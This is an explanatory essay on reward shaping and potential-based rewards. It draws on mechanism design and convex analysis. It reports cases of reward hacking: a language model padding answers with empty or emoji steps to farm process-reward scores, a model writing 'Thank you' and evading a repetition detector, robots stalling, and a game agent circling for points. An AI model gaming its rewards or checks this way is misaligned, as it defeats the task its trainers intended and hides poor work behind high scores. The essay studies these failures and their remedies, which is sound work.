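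To illustrate what went wrong with invented numbers, suppose the credits for one trainload are worth 10 and freight costs 1 each way. Importing then earns 9. If the exporter has to give up equivalent credits, exporting costs 11 and a round trip loses 2. With potentials of 0 for fuel in Canada and 10 for fuel in the United States, neither move earns more than the change in potential. If the exporter can instead give up substitutes that cost only 3, exporting costs 4 and each round trip gains 5. No potential can bound both moves in this case, because it would have to rise by at least 9 on import and fall by at most 4 on export.

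The charge for exporting didn't have to equal the import credit. With these numbers, giving up credits worth 8 would have been enough, because freight covers the rest.

The railway, Canadian National, took in about $2.6 million from the traffic. One of its managers wrote in an email that it would be "the same cars flipping back and forth" and set a target of at least 25 flips by the end of the month. The scheme came to light after Northern Biodiesel, the importer of record, noticed that the same cars were generating new credits on every entry. CBC found no evidence that Bioversel or its partners had broken any laws, although LAist's headline used the word "fraudulent". The companies seem to have done what the rules rewarded, as an agent does when it farms reward.

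### Payments that make people tell the truth

In the train example, the designers of a payment scheme needed every loop to lose money. Researchers in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people with private information, derive the same condition from a different starting point.

Suppose a designer assigns an outcome to each person according to what that person reports about their own preferences. Economists call these private preferences the person's type. Someone of type i values outcome y at bᵢ(y). The designer assigns outcome yᵢ to anyone who reports type i, and charges pᵢ. Telling the truth is best for type i if no other report j leaves them better off:

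bᵢ(yᵢ) − pᵢ ≥ bᵢ(yⱼ) − pⱼ

Rearranging gives

bᵢ(yⱼ) − bᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ pⱼ − pᵢ

The left side is what type i would gain by reporting j if there were no payments. The inequality is the same as the one for a bounding potential, with types as states, misreports as transitions, gains as rewards and payments as the potential. By the same theorem, payments that make the allocation rule truthful exist exactly when no cycle of misreports has a positive total gain. If they exist, we can calculate them from the paths with the highest total gain.

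Rochet proved this in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987), and the result also holds for infinitely many types. He points out an analogy with revealed preference theory, where Afriat's theorem also rules out a kind of cycle. In *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (2024), Rochet looks back on the result and shows how a recursion like the Bellman equation finds the best paths. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) adapts the proof to auctions, with a separate graph for each bidder.

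For example, suppose a buyer values an item at either 3 or 5, and a designer wants to give the buyer the item only if that value is 3. Let d be how much more the buyer pays after reporting 3 than after reporting 5.

- The buyer with a value of 3 gets the item by telling the truth and loses it by reporting 5. Honesty is best only if d is at most 3.
- The buyer with a value of 5 gets nothing by telling the truth and could get the item by reporting 3. Honesty is best only if d is at least 5.

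No payments can meet both requirements. In the loop of misreports, reporting 5 instead of 3 loses 3, and reporting 3 instead of 5 gains 5, for a total gain of 2.

If the designer gives the item to the buyer with the higher value instead, the loop gains 3 and loses 5, for a total of −2. Any price from 3 to 5 then works, and the best-path construction gives the lowest, 3.

### Short loops are not enough

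The buyer's case has only two types, so the designer has one loop to check. With more types, every back-and-forth pair can pass the check while a longer loop fails it. Suppose three types each value their own outcome at 2, the next type's outcome at 3 and the previous type's at 0, with type 1 following type 3. Switching to the next type's outcome gains 1 and switching back loses 2, so every pair loses 1 in total, but the loop 1→2→3→1 gains 3. To prevent these switches, each payment would have to be at least 1 higher than the one before it all the way around the loop, which is impossible.

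Much of the later research is on finding settings where checking pairs is enough. In Rochet's classic example, a single number describes each type, and higher types always value an increase in the good more. An allocation rule then works exactly when higher types never get less. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 2006 that checking pairs is also enough for certain mechanisms without random outcomes. A developer auditing a learned reward function usually can't rely on such structure. Checking that stepping forward and back never earns a net reward wouldn't have caught the six-step garden loop that trainers created for the virtual dogs.

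The question of loop length goes back to the result that Rochet extended, which concerns convex functions. If we use the slope of a convex function at one point to predict its value at another, the prediction is never too high. True changes cancel around a loop, so the predicted changes can't add up to more than zero. For example, if we go from 0 to 1 on x², the predicted change using the slope at 0 is 0, and the true change is +1. On the way back, the predicted change using the slope at 1 is −2, and the true change is −1. The predicted changes add up to −2, and the true changes add up to 0.

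Rockafellar (1966), in *Characterization of the Subdifferentials of Convex Functions*, called this property cyclic monotonicity and proved the converse, that any collection of slopes with the property fits some convex function. The proof builds the function from the best chain of predictions leading to each point, much as Φ comes from the highest-reward path into each state. Rockafellar described the condition as a discrete substitute for two classical ones: that a smooth convex function curves upwards, and that the integral of a conservative field around any closed circuit is zero.

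Rockafellar also thought it plausible, without seriously investigating it, that checking loops of up to n + 1 points would be enough in n dimensions. This is false even in the plane. Suppose the slope at each point is the arrow from the origin to that point, turned by 30 degrees. Every loop of up to six points has a total of zero or less, but seven points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 give a total of about 0.45. As the turn gets smaller, the shortest loop with a positive total gets longer.

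Convexity also connects this theory to the market makers of the previous section, whose cost functions must be convex. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) covers both mechanisms and payments for forecasts with one theorem. An honest person's payoff is the highest payoff available from any report. If the payoff from each report is a straight-line function of the person's type, the maximum of these functions is convex. For the buyer, the slope of this maximum is the probability of getting the item. The rule that favours the buyer with a value of 3 would need a slope of 1 at 3 and 0 at 5, but a convex function's slope never falls.

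### Loops that nobody walks

An agent in a profitable loop returns to its starting state and collects the reward again, but no buyer can go round a loop of misreports and collect its total. A buyer who values an item at 5 can pretend to value it at 3, but they still value it at 5, so they can't then lie as a buyer who really values it at 3. A profitable loop of misreports shows only that, whatever the payments, at least one type of buyer would gain from a single lie.

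A loop with a net gain is therefore a more serious failure for an allocation rule than for a reward function. If a loop of misreports has a net gain, no payments can make truthful reporting optimal under the rule, and the designer has to choose another. A reward function with such a loop of transitions may still lead to the right behaviour, because the agent may get more reward by finishing. The designer of an allocation rule also has to consider every pair of types, because a person can usually report any type, whereas an agent can follow only the transitions that its environment allows.

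Limits on reports can turn the hypothetical loop into a real one. Suppose a person reports an item's value every day, and the true value is 3 on half the days and 5 on the rest. The designer knows these proportions and requires the reports to match them, but makes no payments. Under the rule that gives away the item only after a report of 3, the person can still match the proportions by reporting 3 when the value is 5 and 5 when it is 3, which gains them 2 for each pair of days. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) cites a general result of this kind by Rahman (2010), which shows that honest reporting is best under such quotas for exactly those rules that payments could have made truthful.

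### Discounting weakens the test

It might seem that a discounting agent needs only the obvious change to the inequality:

r(s, s') ≤ γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

But if γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, a potential that satisfies this always exists, no matter how many profitable loops there are. Let V*(s) be the best return from state s. The agent could move from s to s' and then act optimally, so V*(s) ≥ r(s, s') + γV*(s'). Setting Φ = −V* turns this into the inequality above.

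For example, the original ring with a gain of 5 per lap passes at γ = 0.99, even though the best policy at this discount factor is to circle forever. The potentials are about −126.1, −125.4, −124.6 and −123.9, and 0 at the goal. The inequality proves only that no trajectory from state 1 returns more than 126.1, while finishing directly returns about 103. Without discounting, the best return in this ring would be infinite, so the construction would correctly fail.

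A chance that the episode ends has much the same effect. In the ring where the agent falls with probability 1% on each return move, a bounding potential exists in the average sense even without discounting, but the agent's best policy is still to keep looping.

Using the undiscounted inequality for a discounting agent doesn't solve the problem either. On the four-cell track, the shaping rewards that left out γ satisfy the inequality but still made pacing better than finishing.

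What matters for a discounting agent is whether the loop is worth more than finishing. Let W(s) be the return from state s if the agent finishes as intended. The designer can then check on every transition whether

r(s, s') + γW(s') ≤ W(s)

If this always holds, −W is a bounding potential, no trajectory from s returns more than W(s), and finishing as intended is optimal. Loops don't need to be examined separately, because if no single departure from the intended route increases the return, no series of departures does either.

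In the original ring at γ = 0.98, finishing is worth exactly 100 from every state. Going from state 4 to state 1 and then finishing is worth −1 + 98 = 97, so the ring passes. At γ = 0.99, finishing from state 1 is worth 102.97. The same detour is worth −1 + 101.94 = 100.94, more than 100, so the ring fails.

This test requires more knowledge than a search for loops. The designer has to know the intended behaviour and how much reward it earns in every state, which in a large task they can only estimate. A failure can also occur without a loop, since the agent may have found a better route to the goal than the designer had in mind. To tell the two cases apart, the designer has to follow the better policy and see whether it ever finishes.

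## Repetition and stalling: step rewards for language models and robots

Language models trained on step rewards have learned to pad their answers with empty steps. A search for profitable loops misses this padding because every reasoning step makes the text longer, so no state can recur.

Checking for a potential doesn't reveal the problem either. Only one route leads to each state, as on the integer line, so without discounting, any step reward is a difference in potential, where the potential Φ is the total reward for the steps written so far.

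The problem is that this potential can grow large and doesn't end at zero. If a process reward model gives every step 0.9, Φ is 9 after 10 steps and 90 after 100. A length limit caps Φ, but the cap can be many times the reward for a correct answer. Φ is also still 90 when a 100-step answer ends, whereas the theorem requires a final potential of zero. To meet that condition, the developer would have to subtract the accumulated total on the last step, and the step rewards would then sum to zero for every answer.

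The loop returns if we describe the state more coarsely. Suppose we treat two texts as the same state if they differ only by an empty step. Writing an empty step is then a loop of length 1, and it adds reward if the process reward model gives the step a positive score. Merging the texts this way is like dropping the step counter from the ring of four states.

### Empty steps with good scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report an early, clear case in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to solve mathematics problems. The model received a reward of 5 for a correct answer, and a process reward model added up to 1 for each step.

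One problem was to find the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained model's answer opened with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which contained no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were each a single word or an emoji and still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total return was 146.42, so the answer must have had more than 140 steps.

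How Gao and colleagues labelled their training data helps explain these scores. For each step in a sample solution, a language model completed the solution from that point eight times, and the step counted as correct if any completion reached the right answer. An empty step can easily pass this test, because it doesn't stop later steps from solving the problem.

Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions.

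Gao and colleagues tested two common remedies for overlong answers by inserting repeated material into a correct solution, and neither was enough. With a constant penalty per step, repeating a middle step or adding nonsense at the end still increased the return. Averaging the scores over all steps failed when they repeated the final sentence often enough, because any added step that scores above the average raises it.

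### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies of their own. The first, Clip, chooses a threshold η and gives each step

r = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.3 earns −0.6. No step can earn a positive reward, so a potential of zero everywhere is a bounding potential, and extra steps can never increase the return. But because every step now risks a penalty, a model may do better by leaving out a difficult but useful step, unless the reward for a correct answer outweighs that risk.

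The second remedy, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution with K steps, where cₖ is the score of step k, the rewards are

- cₖ − cₖ₊₁ for each step before step K − 1
- cₖ for step K − 1
- 0 for the last step, which the reward for a correct answer already covers

A progress reward would normally run the other way, so that an increase in the score earns something. With Delta, a step earns more if the step after it is worse. This looks perverse, but the later rewards correct it. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7:

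| Step | Score | Delta reward | Sum from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

From any step except the last, the remaining rewards add up to that step's own score. However many steps the model writes, the step rewards for the whole solution total only the first step's score, which is at most 1. (Paying only for new best scores would also cap the total.)

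The training algorithm adjusts the probability of each step according to the rewards from that step on. With Delta, it therefore credits a step with its own score and the correctness of the final answer, but not the scores of later steps. This amounts to γ = 0 for the step scores and γ = 1 for the answer, much like Knox and Stone's heavy discounting of human praise.

Delta therefore isn't potential-based shaping in the theorem's sense, although its terms cancel in a similar way. It favours steps with high scores, so it can change which policy is best.

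The results below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH. "Greedy" means the model always chooses the most probable next token, and "sampled" means it chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With raw step scores, after one pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
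| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with training on correct answers alone, using both remedies changed greedy accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points and raised sampled accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

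### Judging a solution by its worst step

Developers also use process reward models to choose among finished answers, and they often rank each answer by its lowest-scoring step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point out that reinforcement learning instead adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the return from step t is

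G = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps up to and including the worst one share the blame for it, and later steps get neither credit nor blame.

Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6. Their sum is 1.1, and 20 more steps at 0.9 would raise it to 19.1. The minimum is −0.6 in both cases. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so padding can't increase a reward that equals the minimum step score.

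To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight and then sum as usual. The weight of step i is

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

with T = 0.1. Low scores get most of the weight, and as T approaches zero the sum approaches the minimum.

Summing the raw scores made training collapse early, at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. In one training example, the model wrote three high-scoring planning steps and then six solution steps that included mistakes. Summation made the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

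With the minimum, training on step scores alone did about as well as training on correct answers. A mixture, in which the developers supplied the correct answers to a tenth of the problems, did best:

| Starting model | Before training | Step scores only | Correct answers only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
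| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training with step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

Most of the mixture's lead in the 53.3% average comes from a single benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged about 46% and the others about 45%. The table also reports only the best checkpoint from each run, so it leaves out what happened later. In every run that used step scores alone, the model eventually learned to exploit them. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, this began at training step 270, when the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

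By then the model was writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which reads from left to right and so scores a polite phrase without taking into account that no solution follows. I think the minimum makes the problem worse, because once a model has written one acceptable step, another step can lower its reward but never raise it. The mixture avoided the problem because an empty answer never earns the reward for being correct.

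In another failure, the model put its whole solution into one very long step because the training algorithm's original baseline penalized answers with more steps. A baseline is an average that the algorithm subtracts from each result to judge whether it was better than usual. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token instead of per step.

Repetition also returned in a different form in a run with the mixture and doubled step scores. At step 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from answers that a repetition detector flagged didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. The minimum keeps the model from earning extra reward by repeating a good step, but it doesn't penalize repetition.

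### A robot that stops at "good enough"

Robots can farm progress rewards by standing still. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a progress model that compares images from several cameras, taken before and after part of a task. They use these comparisons to estimate progress, Φ, from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. They argue that the obvious reward, the increase in progress Φ(s') − Φ(s), encourages stalling.

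The missing γ has the same effect as on the four-cell track. The robot gains Φ(sₜ) with weight γᵗ⁻¹ when it arrives in state sₜ, but loses it with the smaller weight γᵗ when it moves on. Over an episode of T steps, the return is therefore

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ) + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. If the episode never ends, the last term vanishes, and what remains is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ)

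with the sum running from t = 1 to infinity. The robot can't change the first term. In the second, the weights add up to 1, so the robot earns a weighted average of its future progress. It does better by holding on to high progress than by losing and regaining it, so the leftover reward favours stalling over laps.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the robot will stay in a high-progress state instead of completing the task. This doesn't follow if completing the task ends the episode, because the last term then remains. Whether the robot gets more reward by finishing than by stalling depends on whether the reward includes γ and, separately, on whether the final progress counts as 1 or is reset to 0.

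Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot's first step raises its progress from 0 to 0.9. It can then stay there forever or finish on the next step. The third and fourth columns below give the total progress reward for each choice. The last column shows how likely success must be for an attempt to be worthwhile, assuming that success also earns a base reward of 1 and that a failed attempt ruins the part and ends the episode with progress at 0.

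| Progress reward | Progress at the finish | Stay at 0.9 | Finish | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(s') − Φ(s) | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 45% |
| Φ(s') − Φ(s) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90% |
| γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | Any |
| γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |

Under the base reward alone, any chance of success is worth taking, since staying put earns nothing. Leaving out γ makes the robot too cautious, and resetting the final progress without restoring γ makes it even more cautious. So Tan and colleagues are right that the plain increase can favour staying in a safe state over a risky attempt, even though it doesn't make stalling better than certain success.

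Their remedy adds the standard potential-based reward, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), to a base reward of 1 for completing the task. They say the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), but they again reach this by summing over infinitely many steps. If an episode ends, the total also includes the discounted final potential, and their formula is the same for the last step as for the others. As written, it corresponds to the third row of the table.

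Keeping the final progress does little harm when the robot succeeds, because it mostly adds a second reward for finishing. But it matters if a time limit can end the episode, as on the four-cell track. A robot at 0.9 with one step left keeps its progress by staying put, so trying to finish is again worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 45%.

The base reward has a weakness too. Tan and colleagues count the task as complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so that nobody has to watch the robot. The progress model then supplies both the shaping reward and the base reward. If it wrongly rates an unfamiliar scene at 0.95, the robot receives the full base reward, and by the theorem, shaping preserves that mistake. They offer an optional check that compares two estimates of progress, one measured from the start and the other from the goal. When the two disagree, the system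 mostly keeps its previous estimate.

The experiments support the main argument about stalling. Average success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% with the full method to 41.3% without the potential-based form, the largest drop from removing any single component. Robots trained without it reached "good-enough" states and stayed there. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the missing discount and how much from the way episodes ended. Training the same robot with all four rewards in the table could separate the two.

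In simulation, the shaped reward led to a final success rate of 81.0%, almost the same as the sparse reward's 79.9%. Training with the shaped reward took an average of 395 attempts to reach 80% of its final success rate, compared with 560 for the sparse reward. These results are consistent with a reward that speeds up learning without changing the goal.

### Progress rewards in 2026

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, handle both the discount and the ending as the theorem requires. Their robots choose up to five movements at a time, and the reward for a group of k movements is

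R + γᵏ(1 − d)Φ(s') − Φ(s)

where R is the base reward earned during the group. The number d is 1 if the episode ends there, including at a time limit, and 0 otherwise. The power of γ matters because k steps pass before the next choice. They use γ = 0.998, so the correct factor for five movements is about 0.990. If a developer wrote 0.998 instead, a robot that stayed at 0.9 forever would collect about 0.72 more than it should.

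Nie and colleagues focus mostly on making the potential more accurate. Many progress models learn from successful demonstrations and measure progress by elapsed time, so their estimates may rise even when a robot drops a cup. Nie and colleagues add recordings in which progress stalls, is lost or recovers. People and a language model mark these events, and the progress model is trained to give, for example, a lower estimate just after a drop than just before it.

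To test this, they trained robots on four simulated tasks with the same shaping formula but different progress models. Averaged over all of training, the success rate was 14.9% with no shaping, 19.6% with a model trained on elapsed time alone, and 36.7% with one also trained on the marked events. On a wider set of 40 simulated tasks, their full system averaged a success rate of 62.5%, compared with 44.4% for sparse rewards and 47.5% for the progress model of Tan and colleagues.

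These comparisons vary what the progress model learned, not the form of the reward. They show that a better potential speeds up learning, but they don't test whether potential-based shaping prevents stalling. They also show that shaping can slow learning. On one group of ten tasks, another progress model, Robometer, led to 56.4% success within the training budget, compared with 66.4% for sparse rewards.

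Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, use the plain increase that *Robo-Dopamine* warns against. Their progress model divides a long task into subtasks and gives each an equal share. A robot that has finished six of nine subtasks and half of the seventh has made 6.5/9 of the total progress. If it then drops the screw it is inserting, progress falls to 6/9, but the finished subtasks still count. The reward for a group of H movements that starts at time t is

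Σ γʲ(Φ(sₜ₊ⱼ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ₊ⱼ))

with j running from 0 to H − 1. The discount applies to each increase as a whole, not to the later potential alone, so the incentive to stay in a high-progress state remains.

Cao and colleagues don't cite Ng, Harada and Russell, and switching to the textbook form would not be enough. Cao and colleagues' formula has no separate reward for success, so a potential-based reward alone would give the robot no incentive to do the task. They would also need to add a base reward or let the robot keep the reward for its final progress.

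Robots trained with this reward nevertheless did well on two tasks that the progress model had not seen in training. They succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts at inserting a star-shaped part and 8 of 12 at moving a tube, compared with 10 of 20 and 5 of 12 for the best competing progress models. The training method may have protected them from stalling. The robots learned from about 50 recorded attempts per task and did not experiment during training, so they had little chance to discover that waiting earns reward. An agent that explores with the same reward might well discover this.

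On two longer assembly tasks, Cao and colleagues instead use progress to weight the recorded actions that the robot imitates. Actions followed by a larger increase in progress get more weight. The method never adds these weights up over time, so the robot can't accumulate reward by stalling or repeating itself. After one round of training, the success rate was 58% on both tasks, compared with 42% for unweighted imitation, but each result is based on only 12 trials.

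### Paying an agent to check its work

Developers of language-model agents face a similar choice when they want to encourage good habits. An agent works inside a harness, a program that decides whether the agent should next search for information, use a tool, or write, check, revise or submit a draft. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) trains a small controller to make these decisions while the language model stays fixed.

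Yi and Song prove that giving the controller a small bonus for each check or revision can change which policy is best. Suppose that submitting a finished draft earns 0.90, and that checking it first uses up time and lowers the result to 0.85. A bonus of 0.1 for the check raises that option to 0.95, so the controller learns to make a pointless check. If it can collect the bonus repeatedly, the bonus encourages it to keep checking until it runs out of steps.

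They also prove a version of the potential-based theorem for tasks with a fixed maximum number of steps. The potential may change from one step to the next but must be zero at the end. In their experiments, however, they set the potential to zero throughout and reward only the final result, so the experiments don't test the theorem. The experiments do test whether a controller can learn to check without a bonus for checking.

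In eight kinds of task, the original harness almost never checked a result before submitting it, while the trained controller did so in 5.6% to 17.8% of runs. The average score rose from 0.337 to 0.519 on customer-service tasks and from 0.415 to 0.547 on database tasks. The coding score rose by 0.10, but this is weaker evidence because that score takes testing and checking into account.

Forcing a check before every submission changed the average score by between −2.3 and +0.3 percentage points, depending on the kind of task. Checks seem to be useful mainly when the controller chooses the right moment and acts on the result, but a fixed bonus per check would reward useless checks just as much as useful ones.

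## What potentials leave unprotected, and what other defences add

Potential-based shaping leaves the base reward's optimal policies unchanged, so it doesn't remove any reward farming that the base reward already favours. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

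The game score was the agent's whole reward. Adding a potential would have shifted the returns from circling and from finishing by the same amount, so circling would still have earned more.

DeepMind (2020) describes the same targets as a shaping reward added to the goal of finishing quickly. If that description is correct, the right remedy would have been a potential based on the boat's position along the course, so that turning back would subtract the reward gained by going forward. But this requires a separate base reward for finishing, and in OpenAI's account nobody had written one.

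OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations or human feedback instead, and thought that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. That may be true for this game, but most of the trainers in Knox and Stone's grid experiment gave feedback that created loops with net positive reward.

### Gains without losses

A designer can also break a good potential by using only half of it. Suppose a robot earns any increase in progress but loses nothing when progress falls:

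F = max(Φ(s') − Φ(s), 0)

A robot that moves back and forth between progress levels of 0.3 and 0.5 now earns 0.2 each round trip. At γ = 0.99, doing this forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.99²), or about 10. Finishing from 0.3 earns at most 0.7 for progress plus, say, 1 for success. Moving back and forth is worth more than finishing at any γ above about 0.94. The reward in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle task had the same fault, since it didn't penalise riding away from the goal.

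Designers can have a sensible reason for dropping the penalties for lost progress. Some tasks require a step backwards, such as putting a part down to get a better grip, and a penalty may make the agent less likely to take it.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) uses a reward that counts losses as well as gains. Language models consult one another over several rounds, and in each round a model earns the average of its answer's score, which runs from 0 to 1, and the change in that score. The score is included because the change alone would give nothing to a model that was right from the start and stayed right. Over two rounds, a model that stays right earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while one that switches to a wrong answer and back earns −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. If losses were not penalised, switching would also earn 1, and the reward would not favour keeping a right answer between rounds.

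Adding the score brings back a reward for standing still. This is harmless if the number of rounds is fixed, but a model that could prolong the discussion would gain by doing so.

### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes that each state keeps the same potential. Learned potentials often change, because developers retrain the model that produces them. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the optimal policy still stays the same if the reward is

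F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t' the time at which it arrived in s'. The program has to store the potential on arrival and subtract that same number when the agent leaves. The terms then cancel as before, whatever happens to the potential in between.

Suppose an agent enters a state with a potential of 5, and an update lowers the potential to 3 while the agent is there. With no discounting, the agent earned 5 for arriving and should lose 5 for leaving. If the program looks up the potential again when the agent leaves, the agent loses only 3 and keeps 2. It can repeat the gain whenever the estimate goes back up. Traders could exploit the market maker in the same way when its operator changed the cost function.

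Devlin and Kudenko showed that an agent can converge even if its potential never does, contrary to what some researchers had thought. They demonstrated this with random potentials that never stabilised. With several agents, a changing potential leaves the Nash equilibria the same, although the agents may end up in a different one. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because no set of initial values can account for later changes in the potential. The proof also sums over an endless run, so a task that can end still needs a final potential of zero.

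### Turning advice into a potential

People often find it easier to give advice about actions, such as "go right or down", than to assign a number to every state. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such advice into a changing potential. Let e(s, a) be the advice reward for taking action a in state s. While the agent learns its task, it also learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each action, by moving it towards

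−e(s, a) + γΦ(s', a')

where a' is the next action. Once Φ has settled, rearranging this gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = e(s, a) on average. The shaping reward then equals the advice, yet it has the form of a difference in potential.

That seems doubtful, since Ng, Harada and Russell had proved that rewards outside the potential-based form can change the optimal policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the flaw in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. An ordinary potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Here each action's value drops by its own potential, Φ(s, a), so the agent has to add that potential back before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that the agent could skip this correction if Φ started at zero. But the agent must always add back the current potential, and the starting value is correct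 only for the first step.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3, and an adviser who gave 1 for every move away from the goal. The agent never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration, because the advice had made looping worth more than finishing. From a square next to the goal, finishing is worth 1, while stepping away and back forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10.

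Adding the current potential back fixed the final policy, but even with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. When advice is always positive, the potentials become more and more negative, so adding them back subtracts more from the advised actions than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q(s, a) from the base reward and Φ(s, a) from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

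Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. Good advice sped up learning on a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task, and bad advice on the small grid did no lasting harm.

The advice can still send the agent round loops while ξ is large, and the designer has to decide how long that lasts by choosing C. On the small grid, the best value of C was 50 for good advice and 5 for bad advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tune C this way.

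### The right optimum, but not in time

Even a correct potential guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, and an agent with a limited training budget may never find that policy. Müller and Kudenko analyse the first few updates of a Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at q. The first time the agent tries an action, the estimate for that action rises only if the total reward for the step, including shaping, exceeds (1 − γ)q. If every step has a reward of −1 before shaping and q is 0, a step towards the goal looks like a mistake to the agent unless its shaping reward is greater than 1.

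They correct this by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the terminal ones. This adds b to the shaping reward for every step that doesn't end the episode. The right choice is

b = (1 − γ)q − r

where r is the usual base reward per step. In the example, b is 1.

On a grid with a reward only at the goal, the potential was the distance to the goal, which is a perfect guide. For each of three starting values for the estimates, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched that value. The potential also helped a neural network learn to balance a pole on a cart when b was zero or below, but performance stayed close to zero when b was above zero. In each task, the optimal policy is the same for every value of b.

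The shift can cause problems at exits. On the same grid, with a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.95, setting b to 1 means subtracting 20 from the potential of every ordinary cell. The agent then receives an extra 20 on the last step of an episode, whether it has reached the goal or run out of time. As with any constant potential that is zero at the exits, this cancels out over a whole episode, but an agent early in training has not yet learned that. In some training runs the agent learned the route quickly, while in others it kept returning to a cell where time had once run out.

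### Bonuses paid once

Heavy discounting and limits on step scores, such as Clip, don't require a potential. Neither does giving each bonus only once, for example when the agent first picks up a key.

The agent can't farm a one-time bonus by going in circles, but it may make a detour to collect it. If all the bonuses total at most B, the best policy under the combined reward falls at most B short of the best possible base return, because a larger loss would outweigh the bonuses. Repeatable bonuses have no such limit. With one-time bonuses of 0.2 for a key and 0.25 for a door, an agent that can certainly earn 1 for finishing will not give that up to collect them.

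The state has to record which bonuses the agent has already received. Otherwise, picking up the key is the same transition the first time and the tenth, so a reward of the form R(s, a, s') has to be the same both times. When the state includes this record, the first pickup changes it from "not yet received" to "received", and no action changes it back. The transition that gives the bonus therefore isn't part of any loop.

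The bonus will still be limited if only the program that calculates the reward can read this record. But if the agent can't see the record, the same move will sometimes earn it a bonus and sometimes not, and it may keep returning to places where it once earned one. Showing the agent the record makes the task larger, because ten separate milestones can split each state into as many as 1,024.

### Payment for a new best

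If progress is a single number, one extra number is enough. Let m be the highest progress so far, and pay only for beating it:

F = max(Φ(s') − m, 0)

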